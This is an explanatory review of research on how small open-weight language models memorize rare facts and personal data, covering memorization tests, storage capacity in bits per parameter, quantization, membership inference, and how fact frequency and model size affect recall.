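# Rare facts and personal data in small open-weight language models, and the limits of removing them

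## What does it mean for a small open-weight model to memorize a rare fact?

A language model is a program that computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next in a given text. Chatbots and autocomplete tools use such models. The best-known ones run on their developers' servers, but many developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run, copy and retrain. The smaller open-weight models, with up to about 10 billion parameters, fit on one consumer computer or a phone.

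A small model retains grammar and common knowledge, along with some details that appeared only a few times in its training text, such as an obscure person's birthplace, an email address or a step in a laboratory procedure. Some of these details are private or hazardous. Researchers have tried to measure how much of this material the models retain, and developers have tried to remove it after training or keep it out beforehand. Both efforts depend on a definition of memorization, and several are in use.

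### Parameters, training and quantization

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input text into probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter model is in practice a file containing 7 billion such numbers and a short description of how to combine them, with no separate list of facts. A file of fixed size can store only a limited amount of information, which researchers estimate in bits per parameter.

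Pretraining sets the model's parameters. The developer starts with random values and runs a very large body of text through the model in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next tokens (words or word fragments) in that batch more probable. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

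Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, selected set of texts, such as sample conversations that turn a text-completing model into an assistant. It takes far less computing power than pretraining, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which lets it fit on a phone. The rounding alters the model slightly. For *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) ran their downloaded models at 8 bits to save memory, so their results describe the rounded copies.

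Even a tiny network can memorize a rare string. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on 5 megabytes of financial news, plus one sentence containing a social security number. The network was much too small to memorize all the news text. Yet when the researchers typed the start of the added sentence and the first three digits, it completed the number. Training rewards better prediction of every passage, and since no rule predicts these digits, the network can predict them well only by storing them.

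### The long tail

Most facts are rarely repeated. Word counts in ordinary text roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the k-th most frequent word appears 1/k as often as the most frequent one. Mentions of people and places follow a similar pattern. Suppose a training text mentions a million different people, the most famous of them a million times. Under Zipf's law, the second appears 500,000 times, the tenth 100,000 times, the thousandth 1,000 times and the last once. The top thousand people get just over half of all mentions. The 900,000 least-mentioned people, known as the long tail, appear at most ten times each and together get 16 percent of mentions.

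Real training text is lopsided in the same way. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted country names in the pretraining text of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. China appeared 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. Luxembourg is rare only compared with China, whereas a private individual may appear on one page. Facts are harder to count than names, because a page can mention Luxembourg without giving its area. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) identifies this difficulty as a main obstacle to studying how models memorize facts.

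The rarest facts appear exactly once in the training text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) calls these monofacts. The paper also adopts a distinction from earlier theoretical work between systematic facts, which follow from a rule, and arbitrary facts, which do not. A model can correctly judge that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that pair before, but no rule gives the year *The Shining* came out. Personal details are nearly all arbitrary, so a model can supply them only if it has memorized them or guesses correctly.

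Rare facts are harder for a model to store. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes how a rare fact produces few parameter updates, which later updates from common text can overwrite. A model can also reduce its average error by favouring a generic continuation. The review gives the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, for whom "peasant" is a safer guess than any more specific answer.

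### Repeating a sentence, supplying a fact, guessing

Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, property and value. Suppose one web page in the training text contains this sentence about an invented person: "Jitka Velhartová, a bookbinder born in Brno in 1961, moved to Ghent at the age of nine." One of the triples in it is (Jitka Velhartová, birthplace, Brno).

If the model receives the sentence up to "born in" and completes it exactly, it has memorized the sentence verbatim. Factual memorization means that the model answers "Brno" to differently worded prompts, such as a question about Velhartová's home town, whether or not it can repeat the sentence.

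A model can memorize a text word for word without being able to use the facts it states. Kirchenbauer and colleagues fine-tuned small open-weight models on synthetic documents about fictional events, which made up 5 percent of a mix with ordinary web text. They chose that low share because at 50 or 100 percent the models appeared to memorize the documents word for word, with no phase in which the content carried over to new text. Bare lists of the fictional facts improved question answering least, while varied documents stating the same facts improved it more. Storing a string and being able to use what it states seem to depend on partly different training conditions.

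A model can also give a right answer by luck. A model whose training text never mentioned Velhartová may still answer Brno, because her surname looks Czech and Brno is the second-largest Czech city. The answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the model memorized anything about her. Lucky guesses are a serious concern for birthplaces, occupations and nationalities, but hardly one for a nine-digit phone number, which has a billion possible values.

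Chan and colleagues saw a shortcut of this kind form during training. Early on, when the prompt asked which of two countries was larger, their models picked the one whose name had appeared more often. This shortcut wrongly ranks France above Brazil, but it often produces the right answer because larger countries tend to be mentioned more.

There are several ways to rule out guesses, each with a drawback. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use fictional events and keep only the questions that a strong model could not answer without the document, but invented facts may not behave quite like real ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses real facts, but only properties that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. The cleanest comparison is between a model trained with a given passage and one trained without it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*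 (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this counterfactual memorization and notes that retraining a model for every passage takes too much compute to be practical.

A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate the facts that a model encodes from those that it knows. To test for encoding, they supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the value appears, and count the fact as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right. They switch off step-by-step reasoning for this test so that the model can't work out the value from other facts. To know a fact, the model must also answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed. For Velhartová, it would have to name Brno when given her name, and name her when given a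 bookbinder from Brno who moved to Ghent as a child. A model can fail the second question even if it has encoded the fact.

### Three tests

The most common test gives the model the first part of a passage from its training text and checks whether it reproduces the second part exactly, often with 50 tokens in each part. The model uses greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The test takes little compute, and a single wrong token is enough to fail it. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, a model slightly above the small range. Its greedy output matched the training text for 36 tokens, then diverged because the correct next token was only the second most probable. With random sampling, the model produced the whole 50-token continuation with a probability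 of 16.2 percent, or about once in six tries.

Greedy completion also misses facts that the model can supply only in other words, and it can count copying as recall if the prompt contains the answer. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic records with secret codes in fine-tuning data. When the training prompt showed the code, models could reproduce it from the prompt but fail to recall it once the researchers took it out, even after extensive repetition. Later recall could become reliable when the training prompt hid the code and the model had to predict it from the surrounding context.

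The second test replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. For a continuation of m tokens it multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens:

p = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | prefix, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

One pass through the model gives the probability of each token in the string, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives p, the chance of generating the whole string in one try, without any sampling. The chance of generating it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 16.2 percent, 14 tries give a better than 90 percent chance.

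The same p is stronger evidence of memorization for a longer string. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counts a 50-token continuation as extracted if p is at least 0.1 percent. This requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token, which text outside the training data almost never reaches. The same threshold would be useless for the single word "Brno", since a Czech surname in the prompt could be enough to push p well past 0.1 percent.

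The second test can also miss facts that are present. It scores one exact string, so the probability that the model gives to "the city of Brno" does not count towards "Brno". Many sampling methods keep only the most probable tokens (Cooper and colleagues keep 40), so a value that begins with any other token gets a probability of zero. Badhe and colleagues point out that the correct token for a rare fact is often among those discarded. Gekhman and colleagues found a more extreme case in three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to score candidate answers. In 9 percent of questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples.

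The third test needs no output at all. It scores the true value and a set of false alternatives, here Brno against Prague, Ostrava and other cities, and records where the true one ranks. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced a test of this form for facts, called LAMA. Carlini and colleagues had used ranking for planted secrets, with a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true value)

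A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, so a code ranked first has an exposure of 13.3 and one ranked 5,000th has an exposure of 1. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains that exposure should be roughly 1 if the model has memorized nothing.

Exposure has this clear zero point because the experimenter drew the secret at random, which is not true of Velhartová's birthplace. Prague may outrank Brno merely because the web mentions it more, and Brno will outrank most Czech villages for the same reason, so Brno's rank for her means little without its rank for other people with Czech names. The rank also depends on which alternatives are included. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) remark in *The Future of Facts* that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Ranks can mislead even for planted codes. Schwarzschild and colleagues found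 that codes repeated only twice ranked well above chance when the training data also held codes repeated more often, but at chance when every code appeared just twice.

A high rank also does not show that a user would ever see the fact. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on invented facts, and the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. This gap gives only limited privacy protection, because someone who already has a short list of candidate addresses for a person needs only the ranking.

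The results of all three tests can depend on which name the prompt uses. Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia 12B each question twice, once with the usual name of a person or thing and once with an alternative name. In 23.7 percent of pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong. Across 13 models, changes in spelling, accents or punctuation did the least harm, while aliases and abbreviations did more. Leaving the accent out of "Velhartova" would probably not change a test's result, but using her maiden name might.

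### What changes when the weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit what users get out of it by screening prompts and answers, withholding the token probabilities, or replacing the model. It can also cap the number of queries, which Hayes and colleagues suggest as a way to keep an attacker from making enough tries to extract a string.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control how people use them. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's point that no one can roll back all the copies of a model once the public can download it. They call the fact that anyone can modify a copy at will the defining challenge of open-weight safety. Anyone with a copy can run the page about Velhartová through the model as often as their hardware allows, read off exact probabilities, train a classifier on the activations as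 Gekhman and colleagues did, or fine-tune the model on related text. If the developer trained the model to refuse questions about private people, further training can undo the refusal. The developer can therefore control only what information the published weights contain, and a failed greedy completion is weak evidence that a fact is absent from them.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The developer specifies a forget set, whose influence should disappear, and a retain set, on which performance should stay the same.

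Filtering removes or masks chosen text before or during pretraining so that the model does not learn from it. The filter may be a list of terms, a second model that classifies documents, or both in sequence.

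## How much information fits in a model's parameters?

Capacity is the most information, in bits, that a model of a given size can store about its training data. Researchers measure it by training models on random data, which a model can predict better than chance only by memorizing it.

Choosing between two equally likely answers takes one bit, and choosing among 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. If a trained model gives the right city a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains and the model has stored the other 6.6. The researchers add up the stored bits over the whole dataset, repeat the measurement with larger datasets until the total stops rising, then divide that total by the number of parameters.

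### Three estimates

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a name and six random attributes: gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. The attributes carry 47.6 bits per person. A program wrote them out as English sentences, with 50 possible wordings for each attribute. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters and met each person's facts 1,000 times, nearly always in new words. Only names and attribute values count towards the total:

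bits per parameter = N × [(log₂ N₀ − name loss) + (log₂ S₀ − value loss)] / P

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible attribute combinations and P the number of parameters. The losses are the bits of uncertainty that remain after training. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, more than their estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

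After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could use these stored facts to answer most questions about the other half, though models filled to their limit did somewhat worse. When each biography had one fixed wording, the models stored nearly as many bits, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that models can almost never answer questions with facts learned this way.

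Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 per sequence. They measured how much of a sequence a model had stored by how much its predictions would help to compress it. If a compression program could use those predictions to write the sequence in 200 bits, the model had stored the other 504. Each training run lasted a million steps, with 2,048 sequences per step. The models stored an average of 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit, and the paper's headline figure is 3.6. These models had only about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They also studied models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but used the largest ones to check a different prediction, described below.

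In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on examples drawn from 100,000 random 100-bit sequences according to Zipf's law, so that some sequences were rarer than others, as in real text. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted its bits, each from the ones before, with 90 percent accuracy on average. The models memorized sequences roughly in order of frequency, so they took the rank of the rarest memorized sequence as the number memorized and multiplied it by 100 bits to estimate the information stored. Models with 12 layers, trained for 200,000 steps of 256 sequences, stored about 1 bit per parameter. One-layer models, trained for 80,000 steps, stored about 0.5 bits per parameter.

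### Why the estimates differ

How often the models saw each fact probably explains much of the gap between 2 bits per parameter and 1. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, their models stored only about 1 bit per parameter. In the 12-layer runs of Nguyen and colleagues, Zipf's law implies that the most frequent sequence appeared about 4.2 million times and the rarest about 42 times. Only the 4,200 or so most frequent sequences appeared at least 1,000 times. These models were also still improving slowly when training stopped.

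The 90 percent rule can overcount or undercount the bits a model has stored. If a model assigns 90 percent probability to its prediction for each bit of a 100-bit sequence, and is right 90 percent of the time, it has stored about 53 bits, but the rule counts all 100. At 80 percent, it has stored about 28 bits, but the rule counts none. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their estimate may depend on this threshold, as well as on sequence length, training settings and architecture.

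The gap between 2 bits and 3.6 is harder to explain. Longer training might account for it, since Morris and colleagues would have trained a model on each sequence in a set of 100,000 about 20,000 times. But Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained even longer and still got about 2. They looked for the smallest model that could recall every one of up to 49,920 random triples, allowing up to 40,000 presentations and searching widely for good training settings. On the six largest datasets, that model stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. However, they required perfect recall, so partly learned facts didn't count.

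The same experiment shows that estimates of capacity depend heavily on which parameters one counts. Each invented entity had its own row in a table of token vectors, and on the largest dataset that table held 99 percent of the parameters. The width of the network needed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so looking at width alone makes storage seem far more efficient than a fixed number of bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li leave out unused vocabulary, which reduces the count for one standard model from 124 million parameters to 88 million.

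Measured capacity also depends on the kind of data. A model trained on biographies has to learn English sentences, which don't count towards its measured total, whereas every token of a random string counts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) applied the measure of Morris and colleagues to small models that had to learn one random label for each short input, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. For simpler networks, *Memory 2* (Liu) reports 2.4 bits per parameter with two layers and 1 with a purely linear model. None of these experiments fully separates the causes of the differences.

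Nearly all of these models were built for the experiment. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) instead measures adapters on Qwen2.5, a model family that people download. Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that a user trains while the original weights stay fixed. The paper reports 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable parameter for the smallest kind of adapter. About 2 bits per parameter is therefore a reasonable working figure for well-rehearsed facts, and half a bit is a cautious one.

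### What quantization removes

A parameter that takes up 16 bits on disk and stores about 2 bits of facts should tolerate some rounding. Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing trained models to 8 bits per parameter removed almost none of the stored facts, even in models filled to capacity. Reducing them to 4 bits left about 0.7 bits of facts per parameter.

*Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) repeated the biography test with several rounding methods. A 25-million-parameter model stored about 1.7 bits of information per parameter at 16-bit precision and nearly as much at 8-bit, but only 0.12 to 0.17 at 4-bit and no measurable amount at 3-bit. A model trained at 4-bit precision from the start stored 1.0 to 1.2 bits per parameter.

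Perplexity, the standard measure of prediction quality, can understate such losses. Among models of the same size, those trained with weights limited to three values had 1.6 times the perplexity of the 16-bit model but one-eleventh of its measured capacity. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much of the drop in capacity is lost knowledge, because the damage was concentrated in predictions of the birth month, which the models had never learned.

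Released models seem to survive 4-bit rounding better than the biography models did. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested whether 27 downloadable models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters could define 429 rare English words. The common 4-bit format did no clear damage in models of 1 billion parameters or more. At about 2.6 bits per weight, models under 2 billion lost 20 to 67 percent of the definitions they had given before, while most models above 3 billion kept theirs. One likely reason the biography models did worse is that they were packed with random facts and had no spare capacity. The 4-bit format also keeps more precision in the most sensitive parts of the network. Still, a rare dictionary word appears in far more documents than a private person's phone number does, so the result may not hold for the rarest facts.

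### When the data exceed the capacity

Real training sets are much too large for a model to store. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has room for about 0.002 bits per token, or an eighth of a bit for a 64-token passage.

To study what a model does with text it cannot store in full, the researchers divide what it learns into two parts. Unintended memorization is information about the particular texts in the training set. Generalization is information about the process that produces such texts, such as grammar or arithmetic. To separate the two, they use a reference model, typically a larger one trained on much more text, as a stand-in for general knowledge:

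unintended memorization = bits to encode the text with the reference model − bits to encode it with both models

"With both" means using whichever model predicts the text better. Suppose the sentence about Jitka Velhartová takes 90 bits to encode with the reference model and 30 with the trained model. The unintended memorization is then 60 bits. The bits that the reference model saves by predicting the usual patterns of biographies count as generalization.

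Morris and colleagues trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. With small training sets, the models memorized individual passages. As the set approached the model's capacity, predictions on unseen text got worse, and once it exceeded capacity they improved again, a pattern known as double descent. The researchers suggest that a full model saves space by sharing information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. Unintended memorization per passage then fell. With the largest sets, the model completed training passages word for word no more often than passages it had never seen, so general knowledge could account for its exact completions.

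This makes it hard to tell whether an average document was in the training data, a task called membership inference. The simplest method guesses that a document was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. Morris and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the method's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that is 0.5 here for random guessing, from the model's capacity divided by the number of documents. They then tested the curve on larger models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 19 million, 77 million and 171 million passages, it predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and the observed scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. At 100 or more training tokens per parameter, which they describe as usual today, the curve predicts a score of 0.5 for the average document.

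The prediction is of little use for judging any particular document. In a 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity, Morris and colleagues found that the passages with the rarest words were generally the most memorized. The most extreme was a line of Japanese in a mostly English training set. The model could reproduce the whole line from a single token. The set had no duplicates, so repetition could not be the cause. A model can store an average of an eighth of a bit per passage and still store a few unusual passages completely.

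Repeated documents are also easier to identify as training data. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger method that compares a model's loss on a document with the losses of 128 other models, some trained with the document and some without. The method's score is the chance that it ranks a random training document above a random outside one, so guessing scores 0.5. For a 44-million-parameter model trained on every document once, the score was 0.620. Halving the training set and training on each document twice raised it to 0.744, though part of the increase may come from the smaller set, which leaves more capacity for each document. An attacker would need to train many comparison models, and the score stayed below 0.7 for models trained once on a typical amount of text.

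### Memorizing faster with practice

Capacity limits how much a model can store, but does not determine how quickly it stores a new string. Nguyen and colleagues found that their models generally learned rarer sequences later in training and needed fewer presentations to memorize them. In 12-layer models, a sequence ten times further down the frequency ranking needed about a fifth as many presentations. They call this meta-memorization, meaning that memorizing some sequences makes a model quicker to memorize others.

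To check that the sequences were not the cause, the researchers trained for 40,000 steps and then replaced the whole training set with new random sequences. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after training on them once.

Part of the explanation seems to be that attention layers and feed-forward layers have different roles. The attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, learn a general way to identify a sequence from its beginning, and this ability carries over to new data. The feed-forward layers store what comes next. After the switch, the models could no longer recall the old sequences, but recall rose above chance when the researchers restored the old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights.

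Larger models also memorize faster, which Song and Ye relate to how much of a model's capacity the data take up. By their fitted curve, a small model needs about 37 passes through random data that take up a tenth of its capacity, but about 3,100 passes if the data take up half. The same data take up a smaller share of a larger model's capacity, so the larger model learns them in fewer passes.

Both results come from small models and random data. In related work on ordinary text, Hayes and colleagues found that documents seen later in training tend to be easier to identify as training data. The model may get better at memorizing with practice, or there may be less time for later updates to overwrite those documents. Either way, a model may still memorize information that appears only once, on one web page.

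### Room for a million phone numbers

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters holds 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. A random ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, so it takes log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33, bits to store. A million such numbers take about 33 million bits, which is 1.7 percent of the model's capacity.

The model must also link each number to a name. Allen-Zhu and Li's accounting adds log₂ 160, or about 7 bits per person, to record which million of 160 million possible names occur. This brings the total to 2 percent. Real names and sentences may take more bits. But even at the cautious figure of half a bit per parameter, the names and numbers would take up only about 8 percent of the model, so limited space alone would not prevent it from storing people's data.

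A model can still fail to learn a number that it has room for. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much text about 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once. The models learned almost nothing about these people, but with 100 presentations per fact, the extra text cut capacity for the repeated biographies to a twentieth of what it had been. When each repeated biography began with a special token, like a website's name at the top of a page, capacity fell only by half. More repetition also helped, but even 1,000 presentations left capacity slightly below what 100 had achieved without the extra text.

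## How do a fact's frequency and a model's size decide whether it is recalled?

Larger models recall more facts than smaller ones, and nearly every model recalls common facts more reliably than rare ones. The two effects interact, because a larger model can learn facts that a smaller one fails to learn at the same frequency. Much of the evidence is correlational, since researchers usually study finished models and have to estimate how often a fact appeared in the training text. More recently, several groups have trained models from scratch on text with facts inserted a chosen number of times, which lets them measure the causal effects of frequency and size on recall.

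### Counting documents and page views

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 percent when there were 10,000. People given the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not harder in themselves.

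Such counts run high: when the researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough substitute for frequency. Their test, PopQA, has 14,000 questions about people and things of varying popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15 percent, one with 20 billion scored 16 percent and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 percent. Nearly all the benefit of size came from popular subjects. Even the low scores probably include correct guesses, because accuracy on questions that asked for a country was high and did not depend on popularity.

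Small models released since then show the same gap. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention of a person or thing in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team", and counted the passages in which a question's subject and answer appear together. OLMo 2 1B correctly answered 74 percent of the PopQA questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 14 percent of all PopQA questions. The researchers also trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia alone. These did nearly as well on the frequent pairs (66 percent) but worse overall (7 percent), mostly because they failed on rare facts.

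Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the frequency of the name used in the question, and often also with the total frequency of the person or thing under all its names. Text that uses one name therefore seems to help a model answer questions that use another.

Verbatim memorization also increases with model size and repetition. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters the beginnings of passages from their training data. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages continued exactly for 50 tokens by 19 percentage points. The share also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. To check whether larger models were just better at predicting text, the researchers also tested GPT-2 XL, which is similar in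 size to the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo but was trained on different data. GPT-2 XL completed 6 percent of the same passages, against 40 percent for GPT-Neo. The sample deliberately included many duplicated passages, so these percentages are far higher than the share for the training data as a whole.

### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the bibliographic database OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. An automated service looked up the references, 3,661 after the removal of duplicates, and compared their titles, authors, years and other details with published records. Another language model judged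 their relevance. The product of the two scores is the quality of a reference, from 0 for an invented or irrelevant one to 1 for one that is accurate and relevant. The formula that fitted best was:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. Entering the full parameter count instead would give every model a nearly perfect score. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

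For an 8-billion-parameter model and the topic of climate change, with 1.2 million works, the sum in brackets is 1.34 + 2.80 − 5.19 = −1.05, which gives a quality of 0.26. For the topic with 32 works, the same model gets 0.04. The formula gives these values for other sizes:

| Parameters | 32 works | 40,000 works | 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
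| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Increasing the number of works on a topic tenfold raises the expected quality about as much as doubling the model's size. A topic would need about 240 million works, nearly 30 times as many as "energy" has, for an 8-billion-parameter model to reach an expected quality of 0.5.

Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarest topic, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding does not explain the difference. Both figures are more than 80 times the size of the largest model used in the fit, so neither is a reliable forecast.

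The formula explains 60 percent of the variation in scores. Size alone accounts for 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18. Much of the rest comes from differences in how developers trained the models. Averaged over all topics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, which is lower than the 0.08 of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The formula therefore doesn't reliably predict how a particular small model will score.

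It is also unclear what S measures because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, it mixes two effects. A topic with more works may have more training text about each work, and it offers more acceptable answers. A model asked about climate change can list the ten most famous papers out of a million, while for the rarest topic it must recall much more obscure ones.

Citation counts give some separate evidence that frequency matters. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model could recall less cited papers, which other texts presumably mention less often.

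One of the researchers co-founded the service that checked the references. The other four tested it against human judgements and found that it agreed with 94 percent of them. Every disagreement involved a real paper that the service could not confirm, so these errors did not inflate the scores. A larger limitation is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text these models learned from. Larger models may also have had better training data, and the study cannot separate the effect of better data from the effect of size.

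### Invented references

Models that cannot recall a reference usually write one anyway. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B had learned the format of a reference and filled it with common names. Smith and colleagues could verify 22 of the 215 references that Llama produced. Eight of Llama's nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics.

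Models can recall a reference in part, naming a real paper but getting the year, journal or a co-author wrong. The reference-checking service fully verified 30 percent of the references from Llama 3.1 8B and could not verify 42 percent at all. For the 405-billion-parameter version, it fully verified 72 percent and could not verify 13 percent at all.

An invented answer about a real person can harm that person, but removing stored data would not prevent such answers, because the model builds them from common patterns.

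### Changing the frequency on purpose

Kandpal and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether relevant documents in the training data cause a model to answer correctly. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained it again on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, so those documents had caused the correct answers. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, so we can learn little from the experiment about the rarest facts.

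In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into web text, each between 0 and 256 times, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on it. They chose the number of copies of each text at random, so the difficulty of a text could not explain the results. The larger model memorized more at every number of copies, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies.

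A single copy raised accuracy on PopQA questions in models trained on 100 billion tokens, but the facts in those questions are real, so other pages may also have mentioned them. For Wikipedia passages, the number of copies needed depended on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model, four copies noticeably improved the prediction of a passage, but exact reproduction only began to increase at 16.

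How much the models memorized depended on the number of copies, the total amount of training data, and when the copies appeared. When Wei and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, with the same inserted texts, the models memorized less at the same number of copies. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, a 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end. It retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout.

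Model size also matters when the training data stay fixed. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five models of 160 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the same 131 billion tokens of text. Accuracy on a trivia test rose by about 19.6 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. After an initial phase, further training improved a model much less than a larger size did.

A small model can learn almost none of a set of facts until their frequency in the training text passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies with web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a detail as memorized if the model completed it exactly. With 320,000 biographies, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when the biographies made up 25 percent of the text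 or less, and began to improve steadily once they passed 30 percent. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 80 percent as the biographies' share of the text rose from 30 to 40 percent.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies at 20 percent of the text and ran the 70-million-parameter model until it had been trained on each one about 3,000 times, but its accuracy was still near zero. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which trained on biographies alone, had stored theirs after 1,000 exposures to each.

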